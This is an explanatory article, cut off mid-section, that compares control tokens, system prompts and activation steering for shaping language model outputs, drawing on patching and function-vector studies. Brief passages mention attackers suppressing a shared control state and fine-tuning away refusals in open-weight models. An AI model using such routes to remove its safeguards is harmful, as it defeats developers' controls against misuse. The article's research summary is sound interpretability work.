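# Control tokens, prompts and activation steering compared as ways to control language model behaviour

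## Where tokens, prompts and added vectors enter the model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. The people who build and use these models often want to change how one behaves without building another, for instance to make it give shorter answers or refuse certain requests. They can do this in at least three ways. They can train a control token, a special marker that signals the behaviour they want when it appears in the text. They can write instructions in plain language, which developers usually place before the conversation in a system prompt. Or they can alter the numbers inside the network while it runs, which researchers call activation steering.

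Control tokens, prompts and added vectors can each shorten a model's answers, but it is harder to find out whether they do so through the same internal mechanism. If all three change the same internal state, a developer could monitor that state to detect the behaviour whichever method caused it, and an attacker who learned to suppress that state could defeat all three methods at once. If they work through different mechanisms, a finding about steering may not apply to prompts. Researchers have compared prompts with steering fairly often, mostly in models with public weights and at most about 70 billion parameters (the trained numbers that define a network), but they have included control tokens much less often.

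### From text to next-token probabilities

A developer might want a model to answer the question "How do I get promoted?" briefly. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks the token that ends the response. The answer is brief if that token comes early. Adding the instruction "Answer briefly" changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it, because the model's training included many instructions followed by suitable responses.

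Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a table that gives each token an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The list has 512 numbers in the original design and up to tens of thousands in large models. The embedding of "briefly" is the same whatever text surrounds it. The model incorporates context afterwards, as the embeddings pass through a stack of layers. An earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025) gives the usual number of layers as 12 to 96 or more.

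In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a small feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that starts as the original embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because what one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

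Attention runs in parallel units called heads. Each head computes three vectors from the activation at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, so no position receives information from a later one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position's value, which is the content the position passes on. The weights sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions. If the text contains "Answer briefly", a head at the position where the answer starts can give a large weight to "briefly" and so copy information about length into the residual stream there.

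### Three points of entry

A control token enters the model as an embedding at the input layer. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) made several for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. For each, they added a new word to the vocabulary and trained only its embedding, on 2,100 examples of questions with suitable answers. The user types a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank. By default the model wrote 42.9 sentences on average. A token for single-sentence answers, trained on examples averaging 1.2 sentences, closed 98% of the gap, reducing the average to about two. Because the token comes after the question, it cannot change activations at the question's positions. It affects the answer only through attention from later positions.

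Other developers train the whole model along with its tokens. *Ruler* (2024) describes length tokens placed immediately before the response, and *KAT-V1* (2025) describes a pair of tokens that switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. The model can also produce the token itself. In Thinkless, a system surveyed in *Don't Overthink It* (2025), the first token of the output selects long or short reasoning.

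A system prompt enters the model the same way as a control token, but it uses ordinary words whose embeddings the model already has. An instruction such as "Answer in one or two sentences" takes up several positions, and because it comes before the question, attention can carry its content into the positions of both the question and the answer. The distinction between prompts and control tokens is not sharp, because training can give a fixed phrase of ordinary words the role of a control token. For example, in OpenAI's format for its open gpt-oss models, the system message includes a setting for reasoning effort, which a library converts into tokens along with the rest of the message.

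A steering vector is added to the model's internal activations instead of its input. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, ran a model on many requests with and without an instruction such as "The answer should be brief", and averaged the difference between the two activations at the last input token. They then gave the model new requests with no instruction about length, and added a multiple of that average to the residual stream at one layer and at every position. Asked for a movie plot, the small open model Phi-3 wrote 324 words without the vector, and 228, 203, 81 and 23 words at strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40. Answers to 50 other requests shortened in the same way. Layers before the one where the vector is added compute the same activations as they would without it, until the first altered word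 joins the text and becomes input.

| | Control token | System prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it enters | Input embedding, usually at one position | Input embeddings at many positions | Residual stream, at a chosen layer |
| Who can normally use it | Anyone whose interface accepts the token; making one requires access to the weights | The developer or deployer; users can write similar words in their own messages | Whoever runs the model and can reach its activations |
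| What needs training | One embedding, or the whole model | Nothing new | Nothing, if the vector is an average difference; it still takes example prompts and a search for layer and strength |
| How to undo it | Leave the token out; any fine-tuning of the weights remains | Delete the text | Stop adding the vector |

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) classify control methods by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. Ostermann and colleagues regard only fine-tuning as hard to reverse. The methods differ more in who can use them than in how easily they can be reversed. Customers of a closed commercial model can write prompts but usually cannot change its activations, so almost all direct comparisons of the methods use open models.

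The three categories overlap, since a prompt changes activations too. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token.

### Three meanings of "the same mechanism"

Suppose the token, the prompt and the vector each shorten the answer about promotion to two sentences. Saying they work by the same mechanism could mean that they produce the same output, produce similar activations, or act through the same causal state.

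Running each method on a few hundred questions and comparing the lengths, wording and mistakes of the answers can show whether the outputs match, but not whether the model produced them in the same way. For example, word counts can't show whether a model was brief because it settled on a compressed answer from the first word or because it began an ordinary long answer and the probability of the end token rose early. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) takes up a relevant distinction from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. Because many algorithms can compute the same function, matching outputs, however many, don't establish a shared internal cause.

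The usual measure of similarity between activations is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. One should first subtract the activations of a run with no control token, steering prompt or added vector, because two runs on the same question have similar activations whatever the method. Even after this subtraction, a vector built from "be brief" prompts must resemble the average effect of those prompts at the layer where the experimenter built it, so finding that similarity adds no new information. It is more informative to compare activations at later layers, or to compare the vector's effect with that of a separately trained control token.

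Close geometric similarity does not guarantee a causal role. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that "Cosine similarity measures geometry, not computation." *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into a dictionary of candidate features. It examined whether the dictionary entries that best matched known features also had causal effects. Closer matches tended to have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.66. But one entry with a cosine similarity of 0.92, above the usual threshold for success, never became active for the feature it matched, so removing it changed nothing. That entry came from a deliberately degraded autoencoder, but 2 of the 22 matches in a good autoencoder failed in the same way.

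Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions to leave out a particular word, and found that adding it made the word more likely. The vector was the prompt's own average effect on the activations at that point, yet it pushed the output the opposite way. Subtracting a vector built from instructions to include the word did work. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven moved behaviour in the intended direction on average.

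The strictest meaning is a shared representation, an internal state that two methods both change and that causes the behaviour in both cases. Only intervention can show this, and the standard tool is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on different input.

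1. Run the model on the question with "Answer briefly" and save the activations.
2. Run it on the question with "Answer fully" and note the long answer.
3. Run the "Answer fully" version again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the one from the first run.

If the answer is now short, the copied activation was sufficient for brevity in that context. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the same three runs with landmarks, copying an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". Copying from the long-answer run into the short-answer run tests whether the activation was necessary. The two prompts should differ as little as possible, since a patch can trace only what differs between them.

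Tests of sufficiency and necessity can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. If either of two components is enough to shorten the answer, disabling one has no effect because the other still works, so the necessity test finds neither. The sufficiency test misses both components when shortening requires them together, because inserting only one has no effect. Results also depend on which layer is patched. Patching the whole residual stream near the last layer will transfer the choice of next word no matter what produced it, because that vector already contains the result of every earlier step. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input could lead to different conclusions. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess model, applied six kinds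 of intervention to the same internal states because an effect that appears under only one of them may be a side effect of that intervention.

To show that all three methods share a representation of brevity, an experimenter would have to find a state that differs from the plain run under the token, the prompt and the vector alike, and show that resetting it to its plain value lengthens the answer each time. With steering, resetting the entire residual stream just after the layer where the vector enters deletes the vector, so the answer grows long again whether or not the methods share anything in later layers. The reset therefore has to target something narrower and later, such as the output of a particular attention head.

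### Yardsticks

Control success is how much of the requested behaviour a method produces. For brevity, one can count words. To compare different behaviours on one scale, Hewitt and colleagues take the gap between the model's default behaviour and the token's training examples, and report the percentage that the token closes. Their token for short answers closed 105% of the gap, slightly overshooting the examples, while their token for long answers closed only 36%.

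Coherence is a score for how fluent and sensible a response is, given by a judge that is usually another language model. It helps detect methods that achieve their target effect but make the text much worse. AxBench, a set of tests for steering methods that Hewitt and colleagues also used, includes a similar check in its overall score. A judge gives each response separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for showing the concept, for fluency and for following the original instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

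A fluent answer may still leave out most of what the user needed, as a 23-word movie plot surely does. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes/no questions for each request about what a good response should contain, then score the responses against them. For format instructions, steering alone lowered the scores by roughly as much as the written instruction alone. Part of the loss therefore comes from the constraint itself, so a fair test compares steering with a prompt that contains the same instruction. In a few cases, the steered model produced nonsense or repeated itself.

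Retained ability is performance on unrelated tasks while the control is active. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) measured it with about 200 grade-school mathematics problems at each steering strength it tested. In a separate experiment on the length of reasoning, it excluded failed responses from the average length but also reported the failure rate. The average alone would be misleading because steering towards verbosity can cause more failures, often among the longest responses.

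A method is reliable across inputs if it works on individual inputs as well as on average. Braun and colleagues found that steering effects varied widely between inputs and often ran opposite to the intended direction, even where the average effect was positive. Ostermann and colleagues, drawing on published successes, nonetheless count reliability as a strength of vectors made from activation differences. Counting the inputs on which a method fails or has the opposite effect tests reliability more strictly.

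Resistance to override is how well the behaviour holds when someone works against it. Sometimes an ordinary conflicting request is enough to override it. In one example from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the system prompt required a response that began with "Hello", the user asked for "Greetings", and the model began with "Greetings". An adversarial override is deliberate, and it may rely on access to the model instead of text. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt oss model card* that once a model's weights are public, determined attackers could fine-tune away its refusals, and the company could not then revoke access. Someone who runs their own copy of a model can also leave out the system prompt or steering vector.

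## How control tokens are trained to govern behaviour

A new token does nothing useful until training associates it with a kind of text. Some developers train the whole model on text that contains the token. Others leave the model's weights fixed and train only the token's embedding, as Hewitt and colleagues did with their token for short answers.

### Labels in the training text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text and put a code in front of every training sequence to mark its source. Wikipedia had a code, as did Amazon reviews and a forum for horror stories. An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. CTRL learns p(x|c), the probability of x given the code c, one token at a time:

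p(x|c) = p(x₁|c) × p(x₂|x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ|x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c)

Control codes require no change to the model's architecture. The code is the first token in the sequence, so attention can reach it from every later position, and the model learns to use it because it helps predict what follows. When Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the horror code followed by "A knife", it continued with a stabbing. When they used the review code with the same prompt, it wrote a product review with a rating of 4.0. Users could also combine codes, for instance by adding a rating to the review code. Chat models learn the markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's in much the same way.

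Keskar and colleagues took their labels from the source of each text, without extra annotation. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels that record a judgement about the text. In separate experiments, they trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens to produce less offensive text, less personal information, or Python code that follows the standard style guide.

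To reduce offensive text, the researchers split each training document into sentences and used a classifier to estimate how likely each sentence was to be toxic. They put a "good" marker before sentences that scored below a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model then trained on all the marked text by ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text with the trained model, the researchers started with the "good" marker and set the probability of generating either marker to zero. Otherwise, because nearly every training sentence had its own marker, the model could generate "bad" partway through and continue with toxic text.

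The obvious alternative, filtering out the bad documents, also reduces bad output, but the model then can't learn anything else from them. In two of the three experiments, filtering reduced the model's abilities more than any other method did. With markers, a model can learn grammar and facts from an abusive sentence while learning that abuse follows the "bad" one.

Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples from each model with the same classifier. The average probability of toxicity was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 with the markers, about thirteen times lower. Markers worked less well when they were introduced late in training. In the experiment on personal information, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. A token added to a half-trained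 model also needs a new embedding, and both ability and behaviour got worse for the first 100 million tokens after the researchers introduced one.

The effect on ability depended on the task. The marked models slightly exceeded standard ones at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly matched them on a set of language-understanding tests. On HumanEval, a test of writing working code, they fell behind, and filtering did as well or better. Korbak and colleagues slightly reduced the overall loss of ability by leaving a random 1% of sentences unmarked. They measured ability partly by how closely a model's probabilities matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3's text has no markers between sentences, so it differs from the text the marked models were trained on, and they conjecture that including a few unmarked sentences in training reduces this mismatch. Leaving those sentences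 unmarked had a negligible effect on unwanted text. They also point to Google's PaLM 2, whose developers put control tokens in only a fraction of the training data and still got good results on toxicity.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, up to 5% of the sequence length, and never in safe ones. As the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and steers away from those likely to lead to the token, which the developer does not put in the prompt. The token thus serves as a detector, and control comes from choosing words after the model has computed its probabilities. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains a model during pretraining to read instructions from a channel of features separate from the text, with the aim of keeping instructions apart from the data the model is working on.

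### Switches for reasoning

The control tokens most people now use, usually without seeing them, turn reasoning on and off. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering or answer directly. In the direct mode, the software that formats the conversation adds an empty reasoning block, made up of an opening marker and a closing marker. The model then continues from after the closing marker, where the answer would normally begin.

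In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how completely reasoning can be switched off. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 7,451 tokens with reasoning on and 1,365 with it off. Words such as "wait" and "hmm", which tend to mark a model checking its own work, fell from 66,152 across all responses to 616. The switch has a large effect, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode, averaged 775 tokens and used none of these words.

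Qwen2.5 is a rough baseline because it is a different model. For a cleaner comparison, Wang and colleagues trained copies of one base model on 80,000 examples each, one copy on direct answers only and another on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the mixed model averaged 4,539 tokens with reasoning on and 2,971 with it off, while the direct-only model averaged 430. By the measure Hewitt and colleagues use for their tokens, the switch closed 38% of the gap between the mixed model with reasoning on and the direct-only model. On AIME24, a set of harder problems, the same switch in the same model closed 98%, so a single figure for how well a switch works can be badly misleading.

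Reasoning that leaks through when the switch is off can improve accuracy. In that mode, the mixed model solved 77% of the MATH500 problems, against 53% for the direct-only model. But someone who turned reasoning off to save money would still pay for the leaked reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge the responses of three Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the visible answers with the switch off. These figures are easy to overinterpret, because the paper's example problem includes the written instruction "Please reason step by step", which conflicts with the token. In such cases, a model that shows its steps is partly doing what the user asked.

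Some training choices separate the reasoning and direct-answer modes more cleanly. Wang and colleagues got shorter direct answers by using more data, raising the share of direct answers, taking the two kinds of answer from different questions, and teaching reasoning before the switch between modes. These changes cut the average direct answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and the count of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while maintaining accuracy in both modes. Wang and colleagues suspect that long reasoning examples dominate training when the two kinds are mixed, but they did not test this. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes the incomplete separation to the feedforward parameters that the two modes share, and separates the modes in the architecture itself. The resulting model's direct answers were shorter and more accurate than those of models that relied on training alone.

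### One embedding per behaviour

All these methods change the model's weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the token. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and trained one input embedding for each behaviour. They call these embeddings steering tokens, but the embeddings are control tokens in the sense used here because they enter with the input. Prefix tuning, a related technique, typically also adds trained vectors inside every layer.

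Each token learns to imitate a written instruction. Take the question "Why can't penguins fly?" and the instruction "Answer in French". The researchers run the model on the question with the instruction, and run the same model on the question followed by the new token. They then adjust the token's embedding to bring the two sets of next-token probabilities closer together at every position of a sample answer. For a question x, an answer y, an instruction I and a token b, the quantity to minimise is

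L = KL( P(y | x, I) ‖ P(y | x, b) )

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Radevski and colleagues first flattened both distributions by dividing the model's scores by 10, so that the token had to reproduce the probabilities of unlikely words as well as the most likely one. They used 50,000 questions per behaviour, and worded each instruction ten ways to keep the token from copying the quirks of one phrasing.

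Developers usually want several behaviours at once, such as French and under 50 words. For this the researchers trained one more embedding, an "and" token that sits between two behaviour tokens. At this stage they held the behaviour tokens fixed too. The run to imitate now contained both written instructions, and the loss gained a second term:

L = KL( P(y | x, I₁, I₂) ‖ P(y | x, b₁, and, b₂) ) + 0.5 × Σ cos²(and, b)

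The sum runs over the behaviour tokens in the training pairs. It penalises the "and" embedding for pointing in the same direction as any of their embeddings, to keep "and" from encoding one of those behaviours itself.

The test covered 15 behaviours that a program can check. Each sets the language, word-count range, capitalisation or number of sentences. Four of them (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, three sentences) never appeared during training of the "and" token. A pair or triple of behaviours counts as unseen if it includes any of these four. A response passes only if it meets every constraint.

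On unseen pairs with Qwen3-8B, written instructions passed 71.8% of the time, steering tokens 76.9%, and contrastive steering vectors, which are built from average differences in activations, 0.5%. On unseen triples, instructions scored 54.0%, tokens 59.5%, instructions and tokens combined 62.9%, and the vectors 0.1%.

The tokens' lead over instructions comes from combining behaviours. Tokens and instructions scored about the same on single behaviours (92.0% and 91.7%) and on pairs from the training set. Behaviour tokens placed side by side without the "and" token passed only 33.2% of unseen triples, and 47.1% with the ordinary embedding of the word "and" between them. Instructions also did worse on unseen combinations than on seen ones, so part of the drop is unrelated to learning. Some held-out combinations are awkward in themselves. For example, German capitalises all its nouns, which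 can conflict with rules about capitals.

The advantage over instructions also depends on the model. These are the pass rates on unseen triples that Radevski and colleagues report:

| Model | Instructions | Steering tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 60.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama3-3B | 33.8% | 33.9% | 43.4% |
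| Llama3-8B | 40.2% | 39.5% | 52.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.5% | 35.5% | 37.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 30.9% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 21.1% | 18.8% | 26.7% |

Tokens clearly beat instructions in the Qwen models. Elsewhere the two are close, with instructions ahead in OLMo and Gemma. Using both helps in every model except the smallest Qwen, where tokens alone do better. In Llama3-8B, adding the instruction to the token gains 13 points, which suggests that the two carry partly different information, since the instruction should add little if the token were a perfect substitute for it. But repetition alone might also help, and testing this would require a control with the instruction written twice.

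Control tokens are more sensitive than instructions to the order in which behaviours are listed. Radevski and colleagues tried every order of each combination and measured the gap between the best and worst. For three behaviours on Qwen3-8B, they report two sets of figures, with an average gap of 21 or 26 points for tokens and 15 or 18 for instructions. With four behaviours on Qwen3-14B, the gap was 60 points for tokens and about 20 for instructions, and tokens were also less accurate, at 53.5% compared with 64.4%. The "and" token was trained only on pairs, and it seems to generalise to three behaviours much better than to four.

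### Why the steering vectors failed

Exact formats are close to the worst case for steering vectors, so a score of 0.5% on them is limited evidence about steering in general. To write between 70 and 90 words, a model has to stop at a point that depends on how much it has already written, but a fixed vector has the same value at every position. Answers got shorter as Stolfo and colleagues raised the strength of their brevity vector. One could search for a strength that gives 80 words on average, but the right strength for a movie plot would probably be wrong for a definition.

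That can't be the whole explanation, since a constant push towards Spanish or lower case ought to be enough for those behaviours. The set-up of the baseline also matters. Radevski and colleagues added every vector at the tenth layer with a multiplier of 3, which they had chosen for single behaviours. For combinations they summed the vectors, so two behaviours usually meant a larger total push than the one they had tuned. Even the few responses that passed averaged 1.1 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.9 for both instructions and tokens, and the researchers describe the vectors' outputs as broken. Stolfo and colleagues avoided some of this interference by adding different vectors at different layers.

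The tokens also benefited from training on 50,000 examples, while the vectors were plain averages. Training does not fully explain the difference, because small additions to the weights, trained with the same data and objective, reached only 44.8% on unseen pairs when the researchers merged them. The result still supports the narrow conclusion that summed vectors at one layer and one strength cannot meet several exact constraints at once.

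### One token in place of a long prompt

The same kind of training can compress a whole system prompt. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, replaced prompts of up to about 3,000 tokens with one embedding each, again with the model's weights fixed. Their objective has two parts. The first, with a weight of 0.9, is the KL term above, with the long prompt in place of the instruction. The second, with a weight of 0.1, trains the new token to make the model reproduce the prompt's text when a general-purpose "reconstruct" token follows it.

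They tested four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on role-play, where the prompt describes a character, and on grade-school mathematics, where the prompt consists mostly of worked examples. On average, models given the token scored 98.9% as high as they did with the full prompt. The token also cut the wait for the first word of the answer, by 28% to 59% on the mathematics problems.

The 98.9% figure overstates the method's effectiveness, because some models do nearly as well with no prompt. The smallest Llama scored 43.6% on mathematics with the full prompt, 43.0% with the token, and 42.0% with neither, so the prompt added little for the token to reproduce. The share of the prompt's gain that the token reproduces is more informative. In role-play with Qwen3-4B, the prompt raised the score from 38.8% to 94.5% and the token reached 92.9%, which is 97% of the gain. For Llama-3.1-8B the equivalent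 figure is 65%.

### Matching outputs and matching activations

Both training objectives compare only the model's output probabilities and place no condition on its intermediate layers. Two internal computations that produce the same probabilities get the same loss, so neither objective favours the computation that the instruction triggers.

Dong and colleagues also trained tokens purely to make a model reproduce the text of a prompt. These tokens were nearly useless as instructions. With one of them, the smallest Llama scored 0.08% in role-play, compared with 17.7% with no prompt. Earlier work that they cite found that many different embeddings, in distant parts of the embedding space, can all trigger the same text. So a token's success on one output test doesn't show what else the token will do or where its embedding lies. Dong and colleagues did not compare the activations that their tokens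 and the original prompts produce.

Radevski and colleagues compared the embeddings of their trained tokens with those of ordinary words. The nearest word to the token for French was "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52, and the tokens for length lay near digits such as "50" and "70". The "and" token was not close to anything in the vocabulary, with similarities of about 0.1. This pattern partly reflects the training setup, because each behaviour token started as the average of the embeddings of the words in its instruction, while the "and" token started at zero and was penalised for resembling the others. It therefore does not establish that the behaviour tokens learned the meaning of their instructions or that the "and" token learned a new one. Embeddings are also only the input to the first layer, so similarity there is weak evidence of what the later layers compute.

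The reasoning switch provides more direct evidence. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran Qwen3 models over identical response text twice, once after the prompt for reasoning and once after the prompt with the empty block. They took the average difference between the two sets of activations at a middle layer as a "think direction". Many steering vectors are also differences in means, but this one comes from a few marker tokens instead of an instruction. On a scale along this direction, 0 is the model's normal state with reasoning off and 1 is its state with reasoning on.

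They then looked for the parts of the model that use the empty block. About 90% of attention heads gave it less than 1% of their attention. When they stopped the 5% of heads that attended to it most from doing so, Qwen3-8B moved to 0.78 on the scale, although the block was still in the prompt. Its next-token probabilities moved 72% of the way to those of the reasoning mode. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads moved the model to 0.03. The switch therefore works largely through a small set of heads that keep attending to the markers.

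Later training can weaken this control. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with reasoning switched off, rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, but responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the activations moved to 0.56 on the think scale. The model had partly returned to reasoning, even though the empty block was still in place.

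To check whether this shift caused the improvement, Zhu and colleagues let the trained model write while resetting part of its activations to the original model's values at nearly every layer. Resetting eight dimensions that separate the two modes removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. Resetting eight dimensions of large general variation removed 22%, and so did resetting the think direction alone. A steering vector would normally use this single average direction, which accounted for much less of the gain than the eight mode-separating dimensions together. However, the experiment tested what training changed, and the switch between modes may depend more or less heavily on the think direction. The study compared the markers only with their absence. Testing a written instruction to answer without reasoning would show whether words and markers act through the same heads.

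## How system prompts change the model's processing

A written instruction enters the model as ordinary words, so it can only take effect as an instruction in the layers, where later positions attend to it.

### How later positions read an instruction

No position receives information from a later one, so the activations at a system prompt's positions are the same whatever question follows. Software can compute the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them for every conversation that begins with it. The prompt affects the answer only when attention heads at later positions use those keys and values.

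Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it attend more to them. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares the attention heads that matter most for following instructions in a tuned model with the matching heads in the untuned model. The tuned heads put much more of their attention on the instruction. *HIPO* (2026) describes a training method that rewards compliance with system prompts. After this training, the model attended more to the distant system prompt and less to the user's nearby message as it began its response, although the training objective did not include attention.

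Changing attention weights can show that attention causes compliance, which observing the weights alone cannot. In an experiment in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a Qwen model with half a billion parameters received the system prompt "answer only in French" and then wrote 2,048 tokens. It stayed in French throughout in 31% of samples. Increasing the attention that later positions gave to the system prompt raised this to 94%. A head's weights sum to one, so a short instruction's share can shrink as text accumulates after it, and the boost offsets this. In a slightly larger model, the boost also raised the share of outputs whose second half talked about the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%, though much of this was filler after the story had ended.

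*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a theory of why boosting attention to an instruction helps a model follow it. In this theory, the instruction and the rest of the text are sets of rules that all contribute to the model's next state. The model fails to follow the instruction when the other rules outweigh it, and extra attention increases the instruction's relative weight.

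An instruction not to think about a topic can still make later positions represent that topic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told several models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.1, to think about something such as aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. The internal representation of the topic rose above its baseline in every model. In most models it also rose, though by less, when the instruction was *not* to think about the topic. This fits the finding by Stolfo and colleagues that their vector for leaving out a word made the word more likely.

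### Function vectors

Researchers first looked for an internal state that represents a task in prompts that gave examples rather than instructions. Given "Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt:", a model will usually answer "Cairo", though the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. In 2023, two groups showed that the model forms a compact representation of the task as it processes such a prompt.

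Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models a few examples of a task followed by a dummy query, and saved the activation at the last position in a middle layer. They then ran the models on a new query with no examples, replacing the activation at the same layer with the saved one. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the saved activation, accuracy was only 10–20%. When the prompt contained examples of one task and the saved activation came from a second, the models mostly performed the second. The researchers also converted the saved activations into words, as the model does after its last layer. The top ten words for the capitals task included "capital" and "cities", although neither was in the prompt.

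Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the representation to particular attention heads. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last position.
2. Run it on prompts where the examples have shuffled answers, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. In the shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
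4. Average this rise over tasks, pick the heads with the largest values, and add up their average outputs for one task.

The rise in step 3 is the head's causal indirect effect:

effect(head) = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

The sum in step 4 is the task's function vector. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it combines only 10 heads. Adding it to the residual stream at one layer raised accuracy on six tasks without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole activation, without selecting heads, raised accuracy to only 9.5%, so most of the gain comes from selecting the heads.

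Function vectors also work in text that looks nothing like the original prompts. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J completed "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x 61% of the time, compared with 0% without it. The effect drops sharply when the vector is added at a late layer. Todd and colleagues infer from this that the vector triggers later computation and does not itself contain the answer.

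In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for the uninformative runs they replaced it with random text of similar probability, ordinary prose, or an instruction for a different task. They used about 50 datasets and selected the top 20 heads in each model.

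When prompts contained no examples, the resulting instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The mechanisms for instructions and examples overlapped only partly, with 7 of their top 20 attention heads in common in two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 4 in two versions of an 8-billion-parameter one. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would have 0.4 in common on average, so 4 is about ten times the number expected by chance.

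Davidson and colleagues also built hybrid vectors, using instructions to select the heads and examples to record their outputs, or the reverse. In most tests, the vectors worked better when instructions selected the heads and examples supplied the outputs. This difference would not be expected if both kinds of prompt used the same mechanism. Individual heads also had smaller effects under instructions, which suggests that the model spreads an instruction over more heads.

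Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone. The two may contain different information, but part of the gain comes from stronger steering, since for some models adding the same vector twice did about as well.

Training affects the instruction vectors in particular. The developers of the OLMo-2 family released the model at each stage of training, and the vectors improved after fine-tuning on example responses and again after fine-tuning on preferences between responses. Vectors from tuned models could also steer some of the untuned models from which those tuned models were made. These untuned models could therefore already act on the representation, although they were poor at forming it from an instruction. Davidson and colleagues note that their method did not find a common representation, but that this does not prove none exists.

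### Heads that name the task

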